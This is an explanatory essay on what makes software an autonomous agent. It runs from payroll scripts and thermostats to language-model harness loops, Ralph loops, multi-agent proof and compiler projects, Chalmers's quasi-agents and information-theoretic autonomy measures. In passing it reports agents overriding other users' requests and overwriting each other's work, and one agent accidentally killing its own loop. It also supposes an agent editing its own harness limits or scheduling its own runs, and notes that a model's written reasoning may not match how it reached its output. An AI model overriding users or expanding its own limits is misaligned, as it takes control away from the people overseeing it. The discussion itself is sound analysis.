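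That leaves the requirements about time and later sensing, and an ordinary payroll program fails both. It runs once and then "goes into a coma", as Franklin and Graesser put it, until somebody calls it again. Its output also doesn't normally affect what it senses later. Sumpy's output did, because after it compressed a file, the next listing of the folder showed the compressed version.

These requirements don't depend on what job a program does. Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, but one that watched a person type and corrected mistakes on the fly might well be. Both could use the same dictionary, but the second keeps running, and its corrections become part of the text it continues to read.

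### A program that calls itself once a month

In discussing IBM's definition, Franklin and Graesser ask whether "some degree of independence" would cover a payroll program, and what we should say if the program "called itself on a certain day of the month". They leave the question open, but their own definition suggests an answer.

A script that calls itself on a timer no longer goes into a coma after each run, waiting to be called. It would still be idle for most of the month, but idleness can't disqualify it, since Sumpy puts itself to sleep when the system is busy and a thermostat may do nothing all summer. However, the script's actions still don't normally affect what it reads next. The hours in December's file depend on how long people worked in December, not on what the script did in November. The self-calling script therefore fails Franklin and Graesser's test for one reason instead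 of two.

A clock is an even clearer case of continuity without feedback. In their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call it a "degenerate agent" because it perceives nothing. It can run for years, and its hands move the same way whatever happens around it.

Sensing doesn't guarantee feedback either. Russell and Norvig call an environment episodic if an agent perceives and acts in separate episodes and its actions in one don't affect the next. One of their examples is a robot that picks parts off a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. Putting one part in the wrong bin doesn't change which part arrives next. Similarly, each month is a separate episode for the payroll script.

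The amount of feedback can depend on the timescale. Each movement of the robot's arm towards a part may change what the camera sees, so the robot can have feedback while handling one part but none from one part to the next. Russell and Norvig make a similar point about chess tournaments, where the moves within a game affect one another but the games mostly don't.

The payments can affect later hours. If the script paid nobody in November, people would stop coming to work, the December file would show fewer hours, and the script would send less money, so its output would have changed its later input. But the script would not treat the fall in hours as an error, and it would go on calculating wages as before. An effect counts as feedback in a useful sense only if it reaches the program in a form that the program uses to pursue its agenda. Franklin and Graesser seem to require this with the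 words "so as to". The extra lines suggested earlier, which check for failed payments and resend them, would meet the requirement with or without a timer.

### Heating a room

A heater example shows the difference in numbers. Suppose a room is at 18°C, and a program turns the heater on for ten minutes if the temperature is below 20°C and otherwise leaves it off. Ten minutes of heating warms the room by 1.5 degrees on a normal day, but by only 0.5 degrees on a cold day. For simplicity, assume the room's temperature doesn't change while the heater is off.

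We can call this rule once, replace it with a fixed script that heats for three steps without reading the thermometer, or put it in a loop that takes a new reading before every step.

| Program | Normal day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Rule called once | 18 → 19.5 | 18 → 18.5 |
| Fixed three-step script | 18 → 19.5 → 21 → 22.5 | 18 → 18.5 → 19 → 19.5 |
| Rule in a loop | 18 → 19.5 → 21, then off | 18 → 18.5 → 19 → 19.5 → 20, then off |

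The single call makes the right decision on both days but stops too soon. The fixed script repeats its action, but overshoots by 2.5 degrees on the normal day and falls half a degree short on the cold one. The loop follows the same rule on both days, but heats for two steps on the normal day and four on the cold one. It still overshoots by a degree on the normal day because it reads the thermometer only every ten minutes. If it took a reading every minute, it would stop at 20.1 degrees.

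If each step of heating adds g degrees, the number of steps the room needs is

n = 2/g, rounded up to a whole number.

A programmer who knew g in advance could work out n and write a fixed script that did just as well as the loop. Because the loop uses feedback, it reaches the right number without anyone knowing g, and it would heat for longer if somebody opened a window halfway through.

On a day when each step added two thirds of a degree, the fixed script and the loop would both heat for three steps and leave the room at exactly 20. Someone who watched only on that day could not tell them apart. The script and the loop still differ in behaviour, but an observer has to vary the conditions to see it.

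The looped rule stores nothing. At its third reading on the cold day it receives the number 19, with no indication that the heater has already been on for twenty minutes. The room's temperature reflects the earlier steps. A stateless component can therefore produce behaviour that depends on the past, as long as something else keeps a trace of it and feeds that trace back in.

Now suppose the installer put the thermometer outside, where it is 5°C all day. The program still loops, senses and acts, but the heater doesn't affect the readings, so it never turns off. On a normal day the room reaches 22.5°C after three steps and 27°C after six. Moving the thermometer indoors would supply the missing feedback without changing the code.

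### A language model in a loop

Programmers now largely agree on a description of language-model agents that includes a loop. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions before adopting the one that says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an operation that the harness can carry out for the model, such as listing a folder or running a program. Anthropic describes simple agents as while-loops that alternate between calls to the model and calls to tools. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is also such a loop.

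A minimal version takes about eight lines:

```
history = [task, descriptions of tools]
repeat at most 50 times:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output requests no tool: return output
    result = run the requested tool
    add result to history
return "limit reached"
```

Suppose the payroll script has stopped because it can't find the November hours, and the task is to get the staff paid. A run might go like this:

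| Call | What the model receives | What it outputs | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | The task and the descriptions of tools | A request to list the payroll folder | A listing that includes "hours-nov-FINAL" |
| Round 2 | All of that, plus its first request and the listing | A request to rename the file "hours-nov" and run the script | "500 payments sent" |
| Final call | All of that, plus its second request and the result | A short report, with no request for a tool | Nothing, because the run has ended |

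The program stores the history, which has two items at the start, four after the first round and six after the second. It senses the tools' results, and the run ends when the model's output doesn't request a tool.

Feedback depends on the two lines that add to the history. If a programmer deleted them, the model would receive only the task and the tool descriptions each time. Apart from random variation in its output, it would request the same listing fifty times, and the program would then report that it had reached its limit. The program would still run a language model with tools in a loop, but without feedback. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling execution closed-loop when each decision depends on the updated history of the interaction. The paper counts errors and intermediate changes as feedback, as well as signals of final success.

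The loop alone didn't solve the problem of the misnamed file. If a programmer had put the original payroll script in a loop that reran it after every failure, it would have failed to find the file every time. Even if the loop had passed it a listing of the folder, the script would have had no instructions for using it, whereas the language model could respond to a file name that nobody had anticipated. A loop can provide new information about the world, but how much difference that information makes depends on the component that receives it. A simple component is enough for the heater because its rule needs only one number and two responses.

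The program also relies on its history in a way that the heater doesn't. Willison points out that the earlier steps of the conversation serve as short-term memory, and suggests adding further tools if an agent needs long-term memory. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the harness has to send it the growing history each time. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, then over 100 rounds the model receives

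1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 100,000 = 5,050,000 tokens,

although the history itself is only 100,000 tokens long. InfoQ reports that the Codex loop tries to make better use of caching, which lets a computer reuse its work on text that it has already processed. This saves effort without giving the model a memory of its own.

The history can also grow too long. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for one request and fill the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. The harness then has to shorten the history. If it removed the listing of the payroll folder, the model might have to request the listing again, or might continue with a mistaken idea of which files existed. The heater doesn't have this problem because it can always read the room's current temperature.

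Willison takes the words "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping point. The code above stops when the model reports success, without checking whether anybody has been paid, so a false report after the first round would end the run. The heater, by contrast, turns off because of the state of the room. A more careful programmer would add a test, such as requesting a list of completed payments from the bank. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes such checks in the harness, alongside the control loop and the store of past results.

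Once a run is over, the language-model program is as inactive as the payroll script between paydays. It has feedback during a run, but it starts another only when somebody gives it a task. The payroll script starts by itself on a timer but has no feedback. If someone scheduled the language-model program to look for payroll problems every morning, it would start by itself and have feedback. It would then be hard to deny that the program was an autonomous agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, which allows designers to supply the agenda.

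Other authors also use feedback to draw the boundary, and some add further conditions. For Guo and colleagues, a closed loop separates agents from single calls to a model and from fixed automation scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) also requires lasting effects on the environment, planning over several steps, and an updated representation of the environment's state. That excludes a stateless model called once. The same model with its history could plausibly qualify, because the history represents what has happened so far and the model can use it to plan. A simple thermostat has feedback but would not qualify, because it doesn't plan or store anything.

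### Is a language-model agent "only a loop"?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that a language-model agent is only a function and a loop. The function keeps no state between calls, and the loop is eight lines long. On this view, neither part is autonomous, so combining them can't make an autonomous system.

The last step is wrong because a system can have abilities that none of its parts has. The heater can bring a room to the right temperature by repeatedly applying its rule to readings from an indoor thermometer. Calling the rule only once can't do this, and neither can repetition without the rule and the thermometer. So although the parts aren't autonomous, the whole system might be.

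The argument also proves too much, because it would apply to nearly every artificial agent anyone has designed. Russell and Norvig define an agent program as a function from percepts (sensor inputs) to actions. In their simulator, a separate procedure gives each agent its percept, calls its program to get an action, updates the environment, and repeats until some condition ends the run. This loop is outside the agent program, just as the harness's loop is outside the language model.

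Russell and Norvig's program and a language model in a loop differ slightly in where the memory is kept. The program receives one percept at a time and can keep its own record of earlier ones, whereas the harness passes the model the entire history. But a programmer could wrap the model and its history in one function that took only the latest result. That function would fit Russell and Norvig's description, and the staff would still get paid in the same way.

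Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful actions, usually produces a policy that other software calls at every step. In a video game, the software passes the policy the current screen, applies the button press it returns, and passes it the next screen. Altair's formalism for agents has the same structure.

Agents designed to have something like a person's practical reasoning also depend on a loop. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes agents with beliefs, which hold information about the world, desires, which are objectives, and intentions, which are the courses of action the agent has chosen. In each cycle, the interpreter lists the available options, adds some of them to the intentions and carries out an action. It then checks for outside events and drops any goals that the agent has achieved or that have become impossible. The paper also describes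 an air traffic management system, then on trial at Sydney airport, that ran up to seventy or eighty such agents at once.

They contrast this design with standard programs, which run to completion without reassessing whether what they are doing is still worthwhile. A loop allows reassessment, but reconsidering everything in every cycle would use up time an agent needs for acting. The agent that decided the landing order of planes therefore kept to its plan until all of them had landed, or until it no longer believed the next plane could arrive at its assigned time. A change in the wind alone didn't make it start again. So agents with the same kind of loop may differ greatly in how readily they respond to new information.

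A processor also works in a loop, fetching an instruction, carrying it out and fetching the next, so every program on an ordinary computer depends on a simple repeated operation. If being "only a loop" ruled out autonomy, no such program could be autonomous, however it worked.

A sceptic can accept that conclusion. Varela's followers already deny that today's software is autonomous, because it doesn't produce and maintain itself, and their reason would apply just as well to a program without a loop. A sceptic needs a similar reason about computers in general, which the eight lines of code don't provide.

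If processors running payroll scripts also have the form of a textbook agent, we can't infer from that form that a language-model program is autonomous. Russell and Norvig describe an agent program that adds each new percept to a list and looks up the whole list in a table of actions. Their simulator could run this program in the usual loop, and the program could respond correctly to the results of all its actions. They still say that it "has no autonomy at all", because its designer has built in every choice. Willison also uses the word "agent" without making any claim about autonomy, and holds that AI agents can't form their own goals as people do.

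### A thermostat and a website

A loop can make a program seem like an agent without changing what the program calculates. A comment on a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's report on AI services, illustrates this by comparing Google Maps with a thermostat. People usually think of Google Maps as a tool, even though it searches for routes and can plan around obstacles. A thermostat computes much less, but it receives the actual temperature of a room and directly controls a heater. The commenter then imagines a website where people type in their thermostat's state and read off the right setting for the heater. The website would do the same calculation as the thermostat, but it would no longer seem like an agent.

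Franklin and Graesser's account explains why. They say an agent doesn't need anyone else to supply its input, or to interpret and use its output. The website needs a person for both. If it displays "on" and the visitor closes the page, the room stays cold and the website receives no information about it. Its answer was as good as the thermostat's, so judging the two only by what they compute would mean treating them alike.

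Suppose, though, that a visitor reads the thermometer every ten minutes, types in the number and sets the heater as instructed. On a normal day the room goes from 18 degrees to 19.5 and then to 21, as it did with the looped program. There is now feedback, but it passes through a person, who could stop or decide that 19 degrees is warm enough. An engineer could replace the visitor with a sensor, a switch and a few lines of code. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the whole arrangement would then be an autonomous agent, even though the website would be doing the same calculation as before.

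## If the loop lies outside the model, what is in control?

A sceptic can accept that a language model, its harness and its tools together make up an agent, and still deny that the model controls anything. The model is stateless and does nothing until another program calls it. Ordinary code determines when to call it, which parts of the history to send, which tools it may use and when the run ends. If the harness leaves out the last ten results, those results can't affect the model's output. According to this passive-component objection, the model is no more autonomous than a pocket calculator whose keys an accountant keeps pressing.

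The objection treats several kinds of control as one. Control over timing is probably the least important. Firefighters stay in the station until the alarm rings, but the alarm doesn't determine how they fight the fire. Permissions also leave room for choice. A bank clerk who must refer loans above £10,000 to a manager can still decide whether to approve smaller ones.

The harness stops the run, but the model's output usually determines when. In the program that got the staff paid, a line in the harness ended the run because the model's output no longer requested a tool. With different outputs, the same harness could have ended the run after one call or after forty. It would have ended the run regardless of the output only at the limit of fifty calls.

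The objection is most convincing when applied to memory. If a person remembered nothing from one day to the next and relied on a diary, anyone who rewrote the diary each night could control much of what that person did. A harness has this sort of power over a model.

"Stateless" needs a qualification, because a model can reuse its internal results from earlier tokens instead of starting afresh at every word. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, in which the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 × 80 × 100), each carrying 128 numbers. But a server can delete these numbers and recompute them from the same text, which the harness still supplies.

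### Four ways to arrange the calls

How much control lies outside the model depends on how a programmer arranges calls to the model. The simplest arrangement is a fixed sequence. Suppose that when the payroll script fails, one call classifies the error message, a second drafts a correction and a third checks the draft. The code makes the calls in this order whatever the model outputs. If the cause is a misnamed file and the programmer didn't include a step that lists the folder, the model can't add one. In the loop that ends when the model requests no further tool, the model can request the listing itself.

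In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley described a third arrangement and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form it is one line of code:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

This line gives a prompt file to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gives it the same file again each time it finishes. Claude Code already contains a loop, so this adds a second loop around it. The inner loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, while the outer one repeats indefinitely. Each new session starts without the previous conversation and continues the work using files, including a list of remaining tasks. The prompt tells the model to choose the most important task and do only that.

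*Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* calls this "hands-off", but Huntley sometimes intervened. While the loop was building a new programming language, Huntley watched its output for recurring mistakes and changed the prompt to prevent them. Huntley also threw away the task list several times and ran the loop with different instructions to write a new one.

Early in 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used the same kind of endless loop to run 16 agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The prompt told the model to keep going until the result was perfect, and Carlini remarks in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that on this point the model "has no choice". But nobody assigned the tasks. Each agent picked a problem and claimed it by writing a small text file, so that the others would pick something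 else. Although the loop had no exit, the model's tools could still stop it, and one model did so by accident when it ran a command that shut down the program running its own loop.

A programmer could extend that reach on purpose. A payroll agent with a tool for editing the computer's schedule could arrange its own next run for the 28th. If it had permission to edit its harness, it could raise the limit from fifty calls to five hundred, or change which results the next call receives. Huntley's method allows a little of this. The model can update a file of instructions that later sessions read, for instance after it has found the right command for running the compiler, but the outer loop stays the same.

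| Design | What determines the next step | What determines the stopping point | What determines the next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | The programmer's code | The programmer's code | A person or a timer |
| Loop that ends when the model says so | The model's output | The model's output, up to a limit | A person or a timer |
| Ralph loop | The model's output, given a fixed prompt and the files | The model's output for each session, a person for the whole project | The outer loop, at once |
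| Model that schedules its runs or edits its harness | The model's output | The model's output, within any limits it can't edit | An earlier output, through a timer |

Even in the last design, the model does nothing between calls and a timer starts it, but the model's own earlier output set that timer. When someone sets an alarm clock before bed, we don't say the clock is in charge when it wakes them. The remaining outside controls are the original goal and the engineer's power to take the tools away.

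### Workflows and agents

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguished the first two designs. In a workflow, models and tools follow code paths that a programmer has written, while in an agent the model directs the process. Willison welcomed the definition in a post of the same name. He had complained that most people who talk about agents assume everyone else means the same thing by the word.

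Anthropic's guide distinguishes workflows from agents by what directs the steps, so a workflow can contain a loop. In one of its workflows, one model call translates a literary text and another criticises the translation, and the two repeat until the second call accepts the result. Anthropic classes this as a workflow even though a model's output ends the loop. In another workflow, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance and hands them to other models. It is hard to see why this doesn't count as directing the process. *Workflow vs. Agent* notes that many real systems mix the two, with code determining some steps and a model others.

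By 2026 some writers treated the loop as a defining feature of an agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) require an agent to plan, act on an environment and observe the outcome in a loop. The translator and critic would probably not qualify, since they only revise a text. Reid and colleagues build an agent from a model, a harness that runs the loop, and a scaffold of additional software such as tools and memory. They define autonomy as how far the agent can decide on and carry out actions independently, and observe that the harness may control this through checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Autonomy in this sense belongs to the model, harness and scaffold together, so an engineer could increase it by removing a checkpoint without changing the model.

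### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the location of control as the central choice in designing language-model agents. It describes an agent as a learned core, the model, joined to an engineered runtime, which corresponds to the harness and its tools. The two communicate only through text and structured requests. The paper names the boundary between them after Descartes's division of mind from body, but it makes no claim about minds, and the cut divides the control system. The runtime handles permissions, stopping rules, retries and the format of memory, and the model can respond to these only if the runtime writes them into the model's input.

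Animals have no such cut. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep them upright and breathing, and circuits that evolved later adjust the older ones through dense, continuous connections. Brains predict because prediction helps them control behaviour. Engineers built language models in the opposite order, training them to predict text and attaching them to tools afterwards. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* suggests that this works because people produced much of that text while controlling something, so it records their solutions, procedures and corrections.

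The drawback is that the interface is narrow, because the harness receives only the model's output. Suppose a model's internal state reflects serious doubt about whether "hours-nov-FINAL" is the right file, but it outputs only a request to rename the file. The harness then renames it just as it would have without the doubt. A programmer could add a confidence field to every request and have the harness consult a person whenever the figure is below 80%. This would help if the figures were accurate, but the programmer would have to know beforehand that doubt was worth passing on. In an animal, signals of this kind are always available to the rest of the control system.

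The interface also makes agents sensitive to details of the harness, so changing the layout of a prompt or the format of stored notes can change what an agent does on the same task. A model may therefore seem incapable of something until somebody makes a small repair to its harness. The text that crosses the interface doesn't fully reveal what the model is doing, because its written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its output.

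*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls control exogenous if it lies outside the learned model and endogenous if it lies inside, and describes three design paths. Bounded services keep control outside. For example, a model might draft the payroll correction and leave a clerk to carry it out, which is safer unless the clerk approves everything without checking. Cartesian agents, such as the payroll agent with its loop, divide control between the model and the harness. Integrated agents learn what to remember, when to look for more information and when to stop. MuZero, a program that learns to predict the consequences of its moves and uses the predictions to choose a move, shows what this might involve. Integrated agents may cope better with disturbances, but they are harder to inspect and restrain.

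The cut concerns how a system runs rather than how engineers trained its model, but training can still move control into the model. If engineers reward a model for completing long tasks with tools, it may learn when to retry and when to give up, and the harness no longer needs rules for these decisions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless people deliberately resist it. The objection that the model is a passive component would then apply less and less to new systems, though a harness could still interrupt a model that had learned when to stop.

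### Does divided control break down over long tasks?

One of the weaknesses that *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* attributes to Cartesian agents is that their errors compound. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%,

and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. If something catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the two figures become about 90% and 37%. So a great deal depends on whether the system finds its mistakes.

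By late 2026, teams of Cartesian agents were completing very long tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In September, a researcher and dozens of agents had taken 11 days to produce the first such proof, which was about 13 million lines long. The new proof was a seventh as long.

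Comparing the harnesses is more informative than comparing the speeds. In early attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for this kind of mathematics that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones. Two months later, the November team, which used a newer model, succeeded without such a platform or a researcher directing it. It had ordinary programming tools, a shared store of files and a general-purpose database, which the agents used to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. This is good evidence that agents of this type will not always need elaborate outside control to complete a long project.

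It is weaker evidence that they have become robust in general. The agents had a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were intermediate milestones. They also had 47 smaller results from the September proof. A computer checked every step, so an undetected error couldn't invalidate the rest. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, one every hour and a half on average, each encouraging it to continue. Nobody can tell from a single run how the team would have done without them.

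The agents that built Carlini's compiler also relied on outside checks. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, but most of Carlini's effort went into designing the tests and the rest of their environment. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the files with an established compiler and the rest with the new one, which gave each agent different bugs to find. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks.

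Teams do worse when success is less clearly defined or nobody is clearly in charge. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, the groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. Running the task again saved some of the failed orders, but requiring agents to check their messages before ordering saved more. This rule in the harness enforced a precaution that the models had not reliably taken. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle when they must work as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The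 Fermat team had a hierarchy from the start, with one lead and 999 helpers.

The wording of prompts still matters too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the model whose early version the Fermat team used, includes advice on cases where the model stops before the work is done and on instructions written for earlier models. The Transmitter's essay *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* raises a broader doubt, arguing that we can't combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust goal-directed behaviour to emerge. The proof and the compiler are evidence against this for work that a computer can check, but they don't settle it for cleaning a house, which is one of the essay's examples.

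The Fermat team is also hard to place on a single scale from outside control to inside control. The lead agent divided up the work, which a researcher had previously directed. But a classifier checked each command and file change before it took effect, and none of the agents had internet access. The models therefore planned the work but could not authorise their own actions. People had also chosen the theorem. We need to specify which decisions we mean when we ask where control lies in such a team.

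### The model, the harness or the whole?

Before agents of this kind were common, Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that people tend to see the systems that contain models as more human-like than they are. In the payroll example, neither the model nor the harness could have paid the staff on its own, so if anything was autonomous, it was presumably the two together.

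This resembles the systems reply to an argument by the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book for answering messages in Chinese. The answers are good enough that people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The systems reply is that the person is only part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head, and would still not understand Chinese.

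The systems reply seems more convincing about control than about understanding. We can test whether a whole system controls something by disturbing it and seeing whether it recovers, for example by opening a window in a heated room. Searle's answer has no obvious counterpart here, because a single program that merged the model and the harness would correct the same errors as before. Unlike the person in the Chinese room, who might get bored and send nonsense, a harness has no aims that could compete with the rest of the system. This doesn't show that the whole system governs itself, because its goal may still be somebody else's.

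Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as other people would recall it from memory. Because he always has the notebook with him and trusts its contents, Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. The files in a Ralph loop play a similar role, since the model reads them at the start of every session. But they don't have quite the same authority, as Huntley warns in one of his prompts that the plan "may be incorrect".

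*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that Otto keeps only some of his memory outside his head, whereas a looped model depends on outside software for memory, for turning its choices into actions and for its contact with the world. Otto would still want to see an exhibition without his notebook, but a model without its harness has no project. It is therefore unclear whether to describe the harness as an extension of the model or both as parts of something else.

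The answer affects what counts as interference. If the task list was part of the agent, Huntley tampered with the agent's memory by deleting it; otherwise, Huntley only changed the agent's surroundings. An agent can govern itself while other people change its surroundings, but it is much harder to see how it could do so while they rewrite its memory.

### Chalmers on conversations

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it does. This standard is low, as Chalmers admits in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). A robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it, because we can interpret the machine as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting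 to cover it.

Chalmers rejects the most obvious candidate for the quasi-agent, the model, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company might process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine may be handling many conversations at once. A third candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. Chalmers objects that companies sometimes switch models halfway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

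Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Passing on the history works roughly like memory. This choice matters for the passive-component objection because ordinary software joins the instances into one quasi-agent by routing text from each to the next.

Other philosophers give different answers. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, because the numbers used to compute later tokens connect the steps of a conversation more richly than a transcript could. They report that Jonathan Birch thinks the steps are too weakly connected for anything to persist, and that he regards the lasting conversational partner as an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) consider the character that a model simulates, which at least appears to have a stable personality. Congdon accepts threads only on a very small scale.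 Engineers could in principle alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and Congdon expects the text would still make sense, although no single model would have written it.

Chalmers developed his account for conversations. If we apply it to a Ralph loop, each session is a separate thread, because it starts with a fresh context and receives files instead of the earlier conversation. Carlini's compiler was therefore the work of nearly 2,000 threads. Yet the project kept a direction for two weeks, as agents left notes on failed approaches and later agents read them. No single thread governed the project for that long. If anything did, better candidates are the loop, the files, the tests and the model together, or the same group with Carlini included.

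### Is the boundary only a stipulation?

One objection to that last possibility is that moving the boundary settles the matter by stipulation. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the harness is an outside controller and the model isn't autonomous. Once we include the harness, it is no longer an outside controller, and we say that the system governs itself. By the same method, we could call a puppet autonomous by counting the puppeteer as part of it, or the payroll script autonomous by including the company that wrote it. A definition that measures autonomy with a number has the same problem, since the result can also change with the boundary.

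The objection is right that "this agent is autonomous" is incomplete until somebody has said what the agent includes. But once we count the model and the harness as the agent and leave the user out, whether the agent can finish the payroll without the user's help is a matter of fact. Where we draw the agent's boundary also doesn't change who could have intervened. An engineer who can edit the harness can do so whether or not we count it as part of the agent.

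Defenders of constitutive autonomy think a real agent draws its own boundary. On their view, if we have to choose the boundary, there is no autonomous agent here. This removes the need to stipulate a boundary, but only for someone who already accepts their definition.

We could also draw the boundary around the parts needed to determine a particular decision. The puppeteer doesn't need the puppet to decide what it will do next, so the puppet falls outside the boundary. In the payroll agent, neither the model nor the harness can select a suitable next step without the other, because the choice depends on both the model's parameters and the history that the harness supplies. This is a reason to count them together. This boundary also excludes the electricity supply, which affects whether there is a next step but not which step it is.

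This test still leaves some arbitrary choices. The contents of the payroll folder also affect which step comes next, but nobody would call the folder part of the agent. We can distinguish the two clearly enough here by saying that the agent uses its history to work on the folder. The distinction is harder to make in a Ralph loop, where the task list and notes sit in the same project as the code. The agents read and rewrite all of them, so the same file can be the agent's memory in one session and its work in the next.

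## Can autonomy be given a mathematical definition?

How autonomous an agent is can depend on whether a file counts as its memory or as part of its work, and a formula can measure the difference. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed what they called a tentative measure of autonomy, and remarked that such measures were surprisingly rare for so basic a concept. They started from the ideas that outside factors don't control an autonomous system and that the system determines its own states. Such a system should be hard to predict even from complete knowledge of its surroundings, but much easier to predict once its current state is also known.

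### Information from a system's own past

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x) has entropy

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the state of its environment. The one-step version of the measure is

I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E).

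The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state for someone who knows only the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains if they also know the system's present state. The difference is the information that the system's own present state adds. The full measure uses the environment's history, not just its present state.

Suppose S and E are independent fair bits, so each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and consider four simple devices.

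| Device | Next state | Uncertainty if we know E | Uncertainty if we know E and S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Same as E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | A new random bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or device | 1 if S and E differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blind clock | The opposite of S | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copier scores 0 because its input determines its next state. The coin-tosser also scores 0, which counts in the measure's favour because being unpredictable isn't the same as governing oneself. The exclusive-or device scores 1 because the same input can lead to either state, depending on its previous state.

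The blind clock is a problem because it scores as high as the device that takes its input into account, even though it flips at every step whatever happens around it. Floridi and Sanders's definition counts the pendulum as autonomous for much the same reason.

A clock with more states scores even higher. If the payroll script keeps count of the days in a 30-day month, the count alone gives it log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the operating system keeps the count instead, the count adds nothing to the script's score. Now suppose the script keeps the count, but the environment includes an accurate calendar on the office wall. Anyone who knows the environment can work out what the script's counter shows, so the score falls to 0, even though the script never reads the calendar. If the counter then drifted by an unknown number of days, the score would return to 4.9 bits. The script would then score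 as more autonomous because its clock is wrong, which can't be right.

The measure falls between a behavioural and a structural definition. It depends on a system's internal states, which a behavioural definition would ignore, but only on how often one state follows another, not on the mechanism that connects them.

### Two lamps

Observing which states follow which can't always show what controls what. For example, two halls could each have two lamps, A and B, that are both on all evening half the time and both off all evening the rest of the time. In the first hall, A keeps its state and B copies it. In the second, B keeps its state and A copies it. A record of the lamps would look the same in both halls, but A determines its own state only in the first.

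If we treat A as the system and B as its environment, the measure gives A a score of 0 in both halls, because we can already predict what A will do from B. We could ignore the environment and use I(S′; S) instead, which is the amount of information the present state gives about the next one. That gives A a score of 1 in both halls.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the first formula when the system can't influence its environment, and the second when the system fully controls it. Following this rule gives the right answers here, 1 in the first hall and 0 in the second, but only if we already know which lamp controls the other. When a system and its environment influence each other, as a heater and a room do, neither formula is reliable.

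They therefore also define a causal version for cases where we know how the parts interact. It depends on what would happen if we set the system's state by hand. If we switch A off while B is on, A stays off in the first hall and comes back on in the second. This version is much closer to a structural definition, because it depends on how the system works and not just on what it has done.

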